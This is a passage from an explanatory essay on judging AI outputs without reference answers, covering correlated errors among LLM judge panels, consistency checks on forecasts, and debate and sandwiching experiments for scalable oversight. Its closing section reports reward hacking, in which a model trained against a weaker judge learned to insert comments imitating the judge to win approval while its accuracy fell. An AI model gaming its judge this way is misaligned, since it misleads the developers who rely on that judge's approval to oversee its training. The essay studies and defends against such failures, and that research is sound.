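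To measure dependence, Kohli marked each judge as right or wrong on every item and calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation, ρ, into a number of effective votes. Averaging n independent ratings cuts the variance to 1/n of that of a single rating. If the ratings are correlated, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, so n judges are worth

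n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On RewardBench the average correlation was 0.44, and 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) is about 2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

Kohli also used a simulation to estimate how accurate a majority vote would have been if the judges had erred independently. The simulation kept each judge's pattern of errors and, for the tasks with 100 human labels, accounted for people disagreeing more on some items than others.

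| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy predicted under independence | Actual accuracy of the panel | Gap in points | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 22.0 | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 14.0 | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 7.6 | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 6.8 | 95.5% |

On three of the four tasks, the best single judge beat the panel, but an evaluator needs reference labels to find out which judge is best.

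Even unanimous agreement was weak evidence that an answer was correct. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a unanimous verdict from only three judges as high-confidence.

Some of these "errors" may not be errors, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, nine models that all choose the second are all counted as wrong, even though 40 people agree with them. But such disagreement can't be the main explanation for the models' shared errors. On the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and RewardBench, which has fixed answers, gave the lowest figure in the table.

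Using judges from different developers helped little. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different developers. Changing the prompt wording or the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason before answering made them slightly more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

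Kohli's models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the problem persists with newer ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models from ten providers, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. On the three tasks with 100 human labels per item, the panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes by Kohli's measure. That implies average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, higher than Kohli's, perhaps because the pool contains several versions of the same models. On 1,000 items from Civil Comments, the toxicity dataset that Guerdan and colleagues used, a different panel of 32 was worth 1.7 votes.

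The number depends on what the panel is for. Li and colleagues also measured how closely the split among the models matched the split among people, which matters more for comments that people reasonably see differently. On that measure, the 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people on the language tasks and 1.5 people on toxicity, so two random raters would, on average, have matched how people split over a comment's toxicity more closely than the 32 models did.

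### Testing the estimates against human labels

Low independence doesn't by itself show how wrong a label-free estimate of accuracy would be. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) tested such estimates on a kind of panel that is cheaper to run, in which one model rates each item ten times. They used all 42 combinations of seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, three prompts, and two sets of answers to reasoning questions that people had marked right or wrong.

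On the easier set, ten repeated ratings carried as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Zhang and Martinez then estimated the models' error rates from the ratings alone, treating the repeats as independent. The estimate was too low in all 42 cases. They typically underestimated the sum of the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers rejected by 31 percentage points. The nominal 95% interval for the share of wrong answers accepted never contained the true value. The calculation treats agreement among the repeats as evidence of accuracy, so it can't distinguish a model that makes the same mistake ten times from one that is right ten times.

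Their data come from *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges that normally see the question, the answer to be judged and a reference answer. *VerifyBench* also tested the judges without the reference answer, and their accuracy fell by roughly 5 to 18 points. Llama 4 Scout dropped from 90.0% to 74.0%, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters from 83.3% to 75.0%. A judge without the reference has to solve the problem before it can mark the answer, and it may make the same mistake as the system it is judging.

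On the harder questions, the assumption that judges are better than chance failed as well. Without the reference answer, all seven of Zhang and Martinez's models accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, by 10 to 32 percentage points. These figures are rough because the sample had only 24 right answers, and the best current models would presumably do better. But the label-free method would have swapped right and wrong answers here, and the error couldn't have been detected from the ratings alone.

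### Modelling the dependence

An obvious fix is to let the statistical model include correlated errors. Zhang and Martinez did this by adding one parameter for how strongly repeated ratings of the same item are correlated, which removed much of the bias. On the easier set, the nominal 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted now contained the true value about 90% of the time, but they were 53 points wide on average, too wide to be very informative.

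Estimating the correlation from the same ratings creates a further difficulty. Zhang and Martinez constructed two situations, here rounded, that produce exactly the same data when a model rates every item four times:

| | Share of answers that are right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Correlation between ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 50% | 15% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Situation B | 25% | 38% | 5% | 0.71 |

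An evaluator could not tell which situation they are in from any amount of this kind of data. A fifth rating per item distinguishes the situations, but only if the correlation has the mathematical form that the model assumes.

Medical statisticians had the same problem with diagnostic tests. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the estimated error rates depend on how the analyst assumes the tests' errors are related. According to an NIH summary of their work, it is "generally nearly impossible to distinguish between competing models" from the data. Two analysts can therefore fit the same results equally well but report different accuracies. *Latent Class Analysis*, on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, adds that the models are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests, so a panel of nine judges would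 have the same problem.

This doesn't justify going back to treating a single imperfect judge as the reference. In simulations of medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence still gave much better results than assuming that one imperfect test was always right.

Ameur and colleagues conclude, rightly, it seems, that a limit on the dependence between judges has to come from outside their verdicts, for example from earlier comparisons with people. The evaluator can then report every success rate compatible with that limit. In one of their simulations, an AI agent succeeded at 52.5% of its tasks. Assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2%, while allowing for the true amount of dependence gave a range from 41% to 60%.

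### Different judges, or a few labels

Another approach is to look for judges whose mistakes differ. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation on MNLI, from 0.39 to 0.20, would give nine judges 3.5 effective votes instead of 2.2. Li and colleagues found that picking the most accurate models is a poor way to do this, because the best models tend to fail on the same items. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them with models ranked 15th or lower. In every case they found a swap that made the errors more varied and raised the panel's accuracy, though only by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose and tested the panels on the same labelled items, so the gains on new items may be smaller.

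Judges that use different evidence, as an X-ray and a blood test do, might make a bigger difference. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies part of this idea to factual claims. When a panel accepts a claim but the risk of a shared mistake looks high, the system sends the claim to a judge that checks it against source material. This works only for claims that some source can settle.

Agreement can still be useful for combining scores, a more modest task than measuring accuracy. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) gives more weight to judges whose ratings fit the pattern of the whole panel. On three benchmarks, the combined scores matched human ratings better than a plain average did. The method also assumes independence, however, and in Kohli's results, Dawid and Skene's model beat a majority vote by 0.8 points on AlphaNLI but lost to it by 1.3 points on MNLI. Ahn also needed human ratings to show that the weights helped.

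A small number of trusted labels is the most reliable way to correct for dependence among the judges. According to the NIH summary, once Albert and Dodd had definite results for even a small percentage of cases, their estimates hardly depended on the assumed form of dependence. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges became more dependent. The error stayed at or below 1 point when people labeled a random 10% of the items and the judges were corrected in the same way as a model that reads newspaper articles.

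Zhang and Martinez also revealed the labels of 10% of their items. The average error in the estimated share of right answers then fell from 12 points to 3 where the models were better than chance, and from 27 to 4 where they were worse. The labelled items had nearly the same mix of right and wrong answers as the whole set, which a random sample this small would not guarantee. The labels did not improve the verdicts on individual answers, because knowing that a judge is often wrong doesn't show which of its verdicts are wrong.

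Someone has to be able to produce those labels. People can rate comments for toxicity, even if they disagree. But when a proof or a medical question is beyond every available expert, nobody can label the 10%, so nobody can measure how often the judges fail together. An evaluator could measure the correlation on easier questions that experts can mark, but would then have to argue that the judges share mistakes no more often on the hard ones.

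## Forecasts: checking answers against each other before the outcome is known

If a model gives a party a 70% chance of winning next year's election, even an expert can't supply the reference answer until the election is held. Forecasting is a good place to study substitutes for reference answers because the real answers arrive later. Researchers can score forecasters by another method now, then check whether those with the best scores were also the most accurate.

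The substitute researchers have studied most is checking whether a model's answers contradict each other. The idea comes from software testing, where it was a response to the oracle problem.

### Asking a related question

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, suggested running a program again on a related input, chosen so that the tester knows how the two correct outputs must be related without knowing either. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a network of two-way roads. On a large network, it is hard to tell whether a route is the shortest. But the distance from c to a must equal the distance from a to c. If the route passes through b, the distances from c to b and from b to a must also add up to the total. Their sample program, which has one faulty line, gives 34 as the distance from c to a. The number looks plausible,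 but the reversed trip and the two partial trips together expose the fault.

Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines it as a necessary property of a program over several inputs and their outputs. A program can satisfy one of these relations and still be useless. A program that answered 34 for every pair of points would pass the reversal test but fail the test with partial trips, since 34 + 34 is not 34.

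The method also applies to learned systems such as the runway detector. Suppose the network places a runway corner 300 pixels from the left edge of an image 1,000 pixels wide. In a mirrored copy, it should place the same corner at 700. If it places it at 640 instead, its errors in the two images add up to at least 60 pixels, so it is wrong by at least 30 in one of them. The tester can work this out without a survey of the runway. However, the mistake may be in the mirrored image, and no aircraft will ever approach a mirrored runway, with its painted number reversed. Shifting the frame by 20 pixels avoids this problem, because the camera might really take the new image.

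### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this approach to decisions that people can't grade. They started with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human. Its victories show that it plays well overall, but no human can say whether its evaluation of a particular position is right. However, even a beginner knows that rotating or mirroring the board shouldn't change the evaluation if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 such positions. Leela scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

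Some of the contradictions could lose Leela a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before giving a score reduced the failures only by a factor of three to seven. An algorithm that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random inputs partly reflects how thoroughly the tester searched. A contradiction proves that Leela made a mistake, but it doesn't make Leela a weak player, since a human opponent would make many more mistakes.

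The forecasting models in the study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, did much worse. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-4's totals were off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs, and GPT-3.5's in 52.6%. Some of the sporting records they predicted got worse in later years, which is impossible. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, its failures on opposites fell to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Both models are long out of date, but later work has also found it difficult to make a model consistent in general by fixing one kind of contradiction.

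Researchers also asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made some of the criminal records better or worse. For 78 suspects, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it when the record was made worse. No one may ever learn whether a suspect denied bail would have reoffended. A model that denied bail to everyone would have produced no contradictions.

### Contradictions as bets

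To compare different kinds of contradictions, researchers need a common unit, and they usually use money. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and gives 0.4 to the event not happening. Each probability becomes the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the forecast comes true. A trader who knew nothing about the event could sell the model both tickets for 1.10, pay out exactly 1 whatever happened, and keep 0.10. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book.

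Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if it fits some probability distribution. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses that fitting a distribution is not enough for good behaviour, because the distribution may be terrible. For example, a model that answers 0.5 to everything assigns 0.5 to both an event and its negation. No trader can make a guaranteed profit from that pair, but the answers give no information about whether the event will happen.

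Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built their measure on a slightly different bet. The trader deals with a market maker who starts from the model's probabilities and moves the prices as the trader buys or sells. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. If the model gives p to an event and q to its negation, the measure is

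V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For 0.7 and 0.4, the square roots are 0.648 and 0.346, and V is about 0.011. Paleka and colleagues count a V of 0.01 or more as a failure. A model gets a V of about 0.01 if it gives one party a 50% chance of winning an election and its rival a 60% chance.

The logarithm gives more weight to contradictions near 0 and 1. The probabilities 0.89 and 0.01 also sum to 0.1 less than 1, but their V is 0.057, five times as large. This seems right, because if one of a model's answers puts a risk at 1% and another implies 11%, an insurer, for example, would act very differently depending on which answer it used.

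### How much a contradiction costs

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

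Suppose a system gives a 0.7 probability that an event will happen and a 0.4 probability that it won't. The nearest pair that sums to 1 is 0.65 and 0.35. Switching to this pair lowers the sum of the two squared errors from 0.25 to 0.245 if the event happens, and from 0.85 to 0.845 if it doesn't. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a 2009 theorem that this kind of correction reduces the total error whatever happens. A contradiction between forecasts therefore proves, before the outcome is known, that they are less accurate than they could have been.

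But the improvement in the example is only 0.005, while the two outcomes differ by 0.6. Knowing more about the event could therefore improve a forecast far more than making the numbers consistent. If contradictions predict accuracy at all, the main reason must be that models that contradict themselves also tend to be badly informed or to reason badly. Whether they do is an empirical question.

### Do consistent forecasters turn out to be right?

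Paleka and colleagues tested this with forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all with known outcomes from the summer of 2024. They then generated related questions from these and asked the model each one separately. The table shows the correlation between the arbitrage measure and the Brier score for each of their ten checks. A positive number means forecasters with more contradictions tended to be less accurate. The entries in the third column, for a model that always answers 0.5, follow from the rules.

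| Check | Rule | Does "always 0.5" pass? | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same question, same probability | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
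| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and no more than their sum | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same with three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |

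The negation check, the simplest of the ten, looks useful on one set of questions and worse than useless on the other. The two conditional checks did well on both. They are also among the three checks that a model fails if it always answers 0.5, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A model can pass most of the other checks with vague forecasts, but to pass these it has to estimate how one event affects the probability of another. That may be why they track accuracy better, though the "and" check also did fairly well, and a model that always answers 0.5 passes it.

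Averaged over all ten checks, the arbitrage measure had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on the forecasting sites' questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, so much of what the checks detected may have been general ability. An alternative measure of the same contradictions, based on how far they exceed random noise, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. All these figures come from a small number of forecasters, and the 0.92 correlation is the highest of many.

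Andrews and Sarkar (2026) report a larger effect in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about the next day's return on a stock. The fourteen questions for each stock and day covered every combination of four ranges, such as a fall of more than one standard deviation. They calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee per unit staked. For the pair 0.7 and 0.4, the profit is 0.10 on two tickets, or 0.05 per unit. The models' ranking by this profit was close to their ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

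The profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by profit but only 32 by Brier score. Consistency is thus a sensitive way to rank models, and it can be measured before the outcomes are known. But the size of a difference in consistency is a poor guide to the size of the difference in accuracy. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in their training data, which could have improved their Brier scores.

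The result of a check also depends on how the tester asks the questions. GPT-OSS-120B's answers contradicted each other more when the prompt included an irrelevant remark, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." The contradictions almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen questions in one prompt, presumably because the prompt then showed which numbers had to add up. A tester who wants to learn how consistent a model's answers will be across users who each ask one question has to ask the questions separately.

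### Training models to be consistent

If consistency is mainly a result of good forecasting, making forecasts consistent may not improve them. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. It asks a model a question and some related ones, finds the consistent probabilities that a trader would bet on, and returns those as its forecast. With GPT-4o mini, the system became more consistent on the checks built into it, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to satisfy the measure without forecasting better.

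Dragonevskiy trained small models against an adversary that looked for bets with guaranteed profits, and contradictions between statements and their negations fell about a hundredfold. But in half of the runs, the models collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a term for calibration (events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time) prevented the collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model showed almost no contradictions, but it was nearly certain about most of its answers, and Dragonevskiy concludes that part of its apparent consistency was misplaced confidence.

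In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) made forecasts both more consistent and more accurate. They had GPT-5.1 forecast each question and a group of related ones, then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and revise the probabilities. The training rewarded consistency, but it also used the outcomes of past questions. On new questions from May to July 2026, the Brier score fell by 9.3% and contradictions fell by 82–90%.

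Comparisons by Yuan and colleagues suggest that a contradiction between forecasts is useful mostly as a sign that some of the reasoning needs rechecking. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set, which removes every contradiction without rechecking any reasoning, improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without the special training also produced perfectly consistent forecasts, but its Brier score was 4% worse than that of the contradictory originals. When Yuan and colleagues hid GPT-5.1's reasoning from their own model, that model lost most of its advantage, and the improvement shrank to 2.7%.

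Training a model on outcomes looks more promising than training it for consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions and found fewer contradictions on Paleka and colleagues' checks, although they had not trained it for consistency. This makes sense because the true probabilities can't contradict one another, so forecasts close to them have little room for contradictions. But consistent forecasts can still be far from the true probabilities.

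### What the outcomes settled

Consistency checks can't show whether the best AI forecasters are as good as the best people. Since 2024, Metaculus has been testing this by giving bots and professional forecasters the same questions and waiting for the outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. If the two teams were now equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the 2026 one about 94% of the time. Even so, four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot.

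The result for larger teams suggests that agreement among forecasts is a risky substitute for known outcomes. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points and did worse than a team of the best ten, which could be identified only from resolved questions.

However, outcomes are weak evidence about any single forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that early in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year at 5%. AI then solved one. The forecast's squared error is 0.9025, close to the worst possible, but one in twenty events with a 5% chance will happen, so this outcome doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, which is stronger evidence that it was. By contrast, if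 a system forecasts 0.7 for an event and 0.4 for its negation, a tester can tell the same day that at least one number is wrong, though not which one or whether either is far off.

Finding no contradiction shows only that the answers collected so far fit at least one possible distribution. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No set of questions about stock prices, however large, would reveal a contradiction in this forecaster's answers, but the next day's prices would show that the forecast was wrong.

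The professionals' near-tie with the bots also covers only questions that resolve quickly. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this point about Metaculus's tournaments, and it is no less true because the company sells human forecasting. Alexander adds conditional questions, such as how a change in policing would affect crime if a city adopted it. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Questions about causes are even harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other policy. To get around this, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. This gives them reference answers they could never get in the real world, but only about the game.

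Contradictions are among the few things that can be checked today in forecasts about the distant future. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about single-day stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found that its contradictions allowed three to four times as much guaranteed profit as they did for next-day returns. These contradictions prove that some of the long-range forecasts are wrong. They don't show that a model with fewer contradictions would be more accurate at that range, because the evidence linking the two comes from questions that resolved within months. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. The models they tested will be obsolete by then, but the outcomes will show whether the link holds over several years.

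## Debate experiments: judging answers that the judge cannot check

Someone who asks an AI model to explain a scan, or to prove a theorem in a field they don't know, may never find out whether the answer is right, whereas forecasters eventually do. Consistency checks can't establish whether it is right either.

Researchers test the judging procedure instead of the answers. They choose questions whose answers they know, hide those answers from the judge, and count how often the procedure leads the judge to the right answer. If it does so often enough, they argue, people can also rely on it for questions that nobody can answer.

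### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the design behind many of these tests in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She suggested choosing a task on which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, which is why researchers call the design "sandwiching". Her example was GPT-3, an early language model that was trained on a great deal of medical text but did not reliably give the best advice it could. People without medical training might try to get good advice from the model, using any method they like, and doctors would then judge how well they had done. The doctors must not help before then, because the result would partly measure their knowledge.

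Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version that used existing answer keys in place of the experts. ("Scalable oversight" means supervising systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors.) Participants could question a chatbot before answering. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, they got 57% right alone and 75% with the chatbot, which scored at most 66% alone. On questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read, they got 49% right alone and 77% with the chatbot, which scored 67% alone. Estimated scores were 90% for experts on MMLU and 94% for people with time to read the story.

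The participants' confidence was a poor guide to when they were wrong. When Bowman and colleagues combined four people's answers to each of 100 MMLU questions, the group had the highest possible confidence on 84 of them and was wrong on about a fifth of those. The test was also easier than real use in one important way, because participants saw the right answer after each question. People who ask a model questions they can't answer themselves have to decide without that feedback whether their method is good enough.

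### Two advocates and a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. For example, a judge who can't follow a 300-line proof may still be able to check line 214 once the opposing model points out a mistake there. Debate fails if the argument is so tangled that the opposing model can't find the mistake or can't explain it to the judge.

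Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known early result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions about short science-fiction stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Over three rounds, each debater made arguments of up to 150 words. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

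| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate | Judge can read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so debate helped a lot, and judges did almost as well as if they had read the story. Judges were also more accurate when they were confident, getting 94% right on the 65% of questions where their confidence was at least 75%.

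Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and choosing the one that another model rated most convincing. The judge became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. Developers can measure persuasiveness without reference answers, so they can train models to win debates if winning goes together with telling the truth. They need a test with known answers to find out whether it does.

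This test favored debate, however, because the judge lacked only a text, and an accurate quotation can supply the missing part. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without checked quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. But if a judge lacks the skill to follow a proof, an accurate quotation from it won't supply that skill.

### When the judge can see everything

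Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, only three of which hid a text from the judge. On those three, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though giving the judge the text worked better still. On five other sets, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, judges saw everything the debaters saw. Debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate on these sets than it was when answering alone, and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters, did better without a debate. Debate seems to help only judges that need help with the question and are capable enough to use it.

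Debate beat a single adviser on all nine sets, but a single adviser is easy to beat when it argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right for 84% of the questions without a hidden text or images. Judges were much better at noticing its mistakes when an opponent argued back, but they also rejected more of its right answers. This trade-off may suit someone using a model that is usually right, if accepting a wrong answer would be harmful and rejecting a right one only means asking an expert.

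*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. One model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a second copy of it said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Without the second copy, the first defended its own answer. Elasky and colleagues scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

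| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

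In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less after a critic objected, treating the objection as testimony to summarise. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single independent critique.

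Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but the explanation makes sense and suggests two things to check before relying on a critic. A developer can read transcripts to see whether the judge checks objections, but finding out whether the critic is better than the judge requires problems with known answers. Elasky and colleagues could get those answers by running programs against test cases, which is impossible for medical advice.

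### Judges who start out wrong

Judges also bring beliefs to a debate, which a persuasive model could exploit. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 people who accepted mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with a single adviser. Debate improved the sceptics' accuracy as much as the others'. The models had relevant sources to cite, so they may again have helped partly by supplying evidence that the judges lacked.

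In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. They chose judges so that about half began with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific question on the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

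The rise of 16 points is less impressive than it looks, because judges who tossed a coin would have risen from 41% to about 50%. With 92 judges, the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. Better evidence comes from another 127 people, who went from 52% to 63% after reading a debate. Discussing it in groups afterwards didn't help. Confidence was also a less useful guide to accuracy than in Khan and colleagues' test. Only 28% of judgements were made with at least 85% confidence, and a quarter of those were wrong.

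AI judges began with better answers than people did and improved less. The table shows the AI judges' accuracy when the researchers gave them no initial beliefs.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

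Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant, and Gemma's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When copies of the same model discussed a case, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. The opposite happened in panels of different models.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with AI judges because these are cheap to run, but their results don't reliably predict how well people will judge. In Khan and colleagues' test, people were better judges than models. In Rahman and colleagues' test, the best AI judges, which the researchers had told to imitate particular kinds of people, were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

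### When the model trains against its judge

A judging procedure can also stop working when a developer rewards a model for convincing the judge, because the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied it in mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses an AI judge's verdicts as the reward.) They knew the correct answers but used them for training only in a comparison run.

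A model that trained alone against a weaker judge reached 72.6% accuracy and then got worse, even as the judge approved more of its answers. It had learned to add comments that looked as if the judge had written them. After 30% of the training, about 90% of its answers contained them. A developer without reference answers would have seen only the rising approval and might have concluded that the model was improving.

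In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the critic earned a reward when the judge rejected one. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the real answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The gain is small, but the stability matters more, since a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training.

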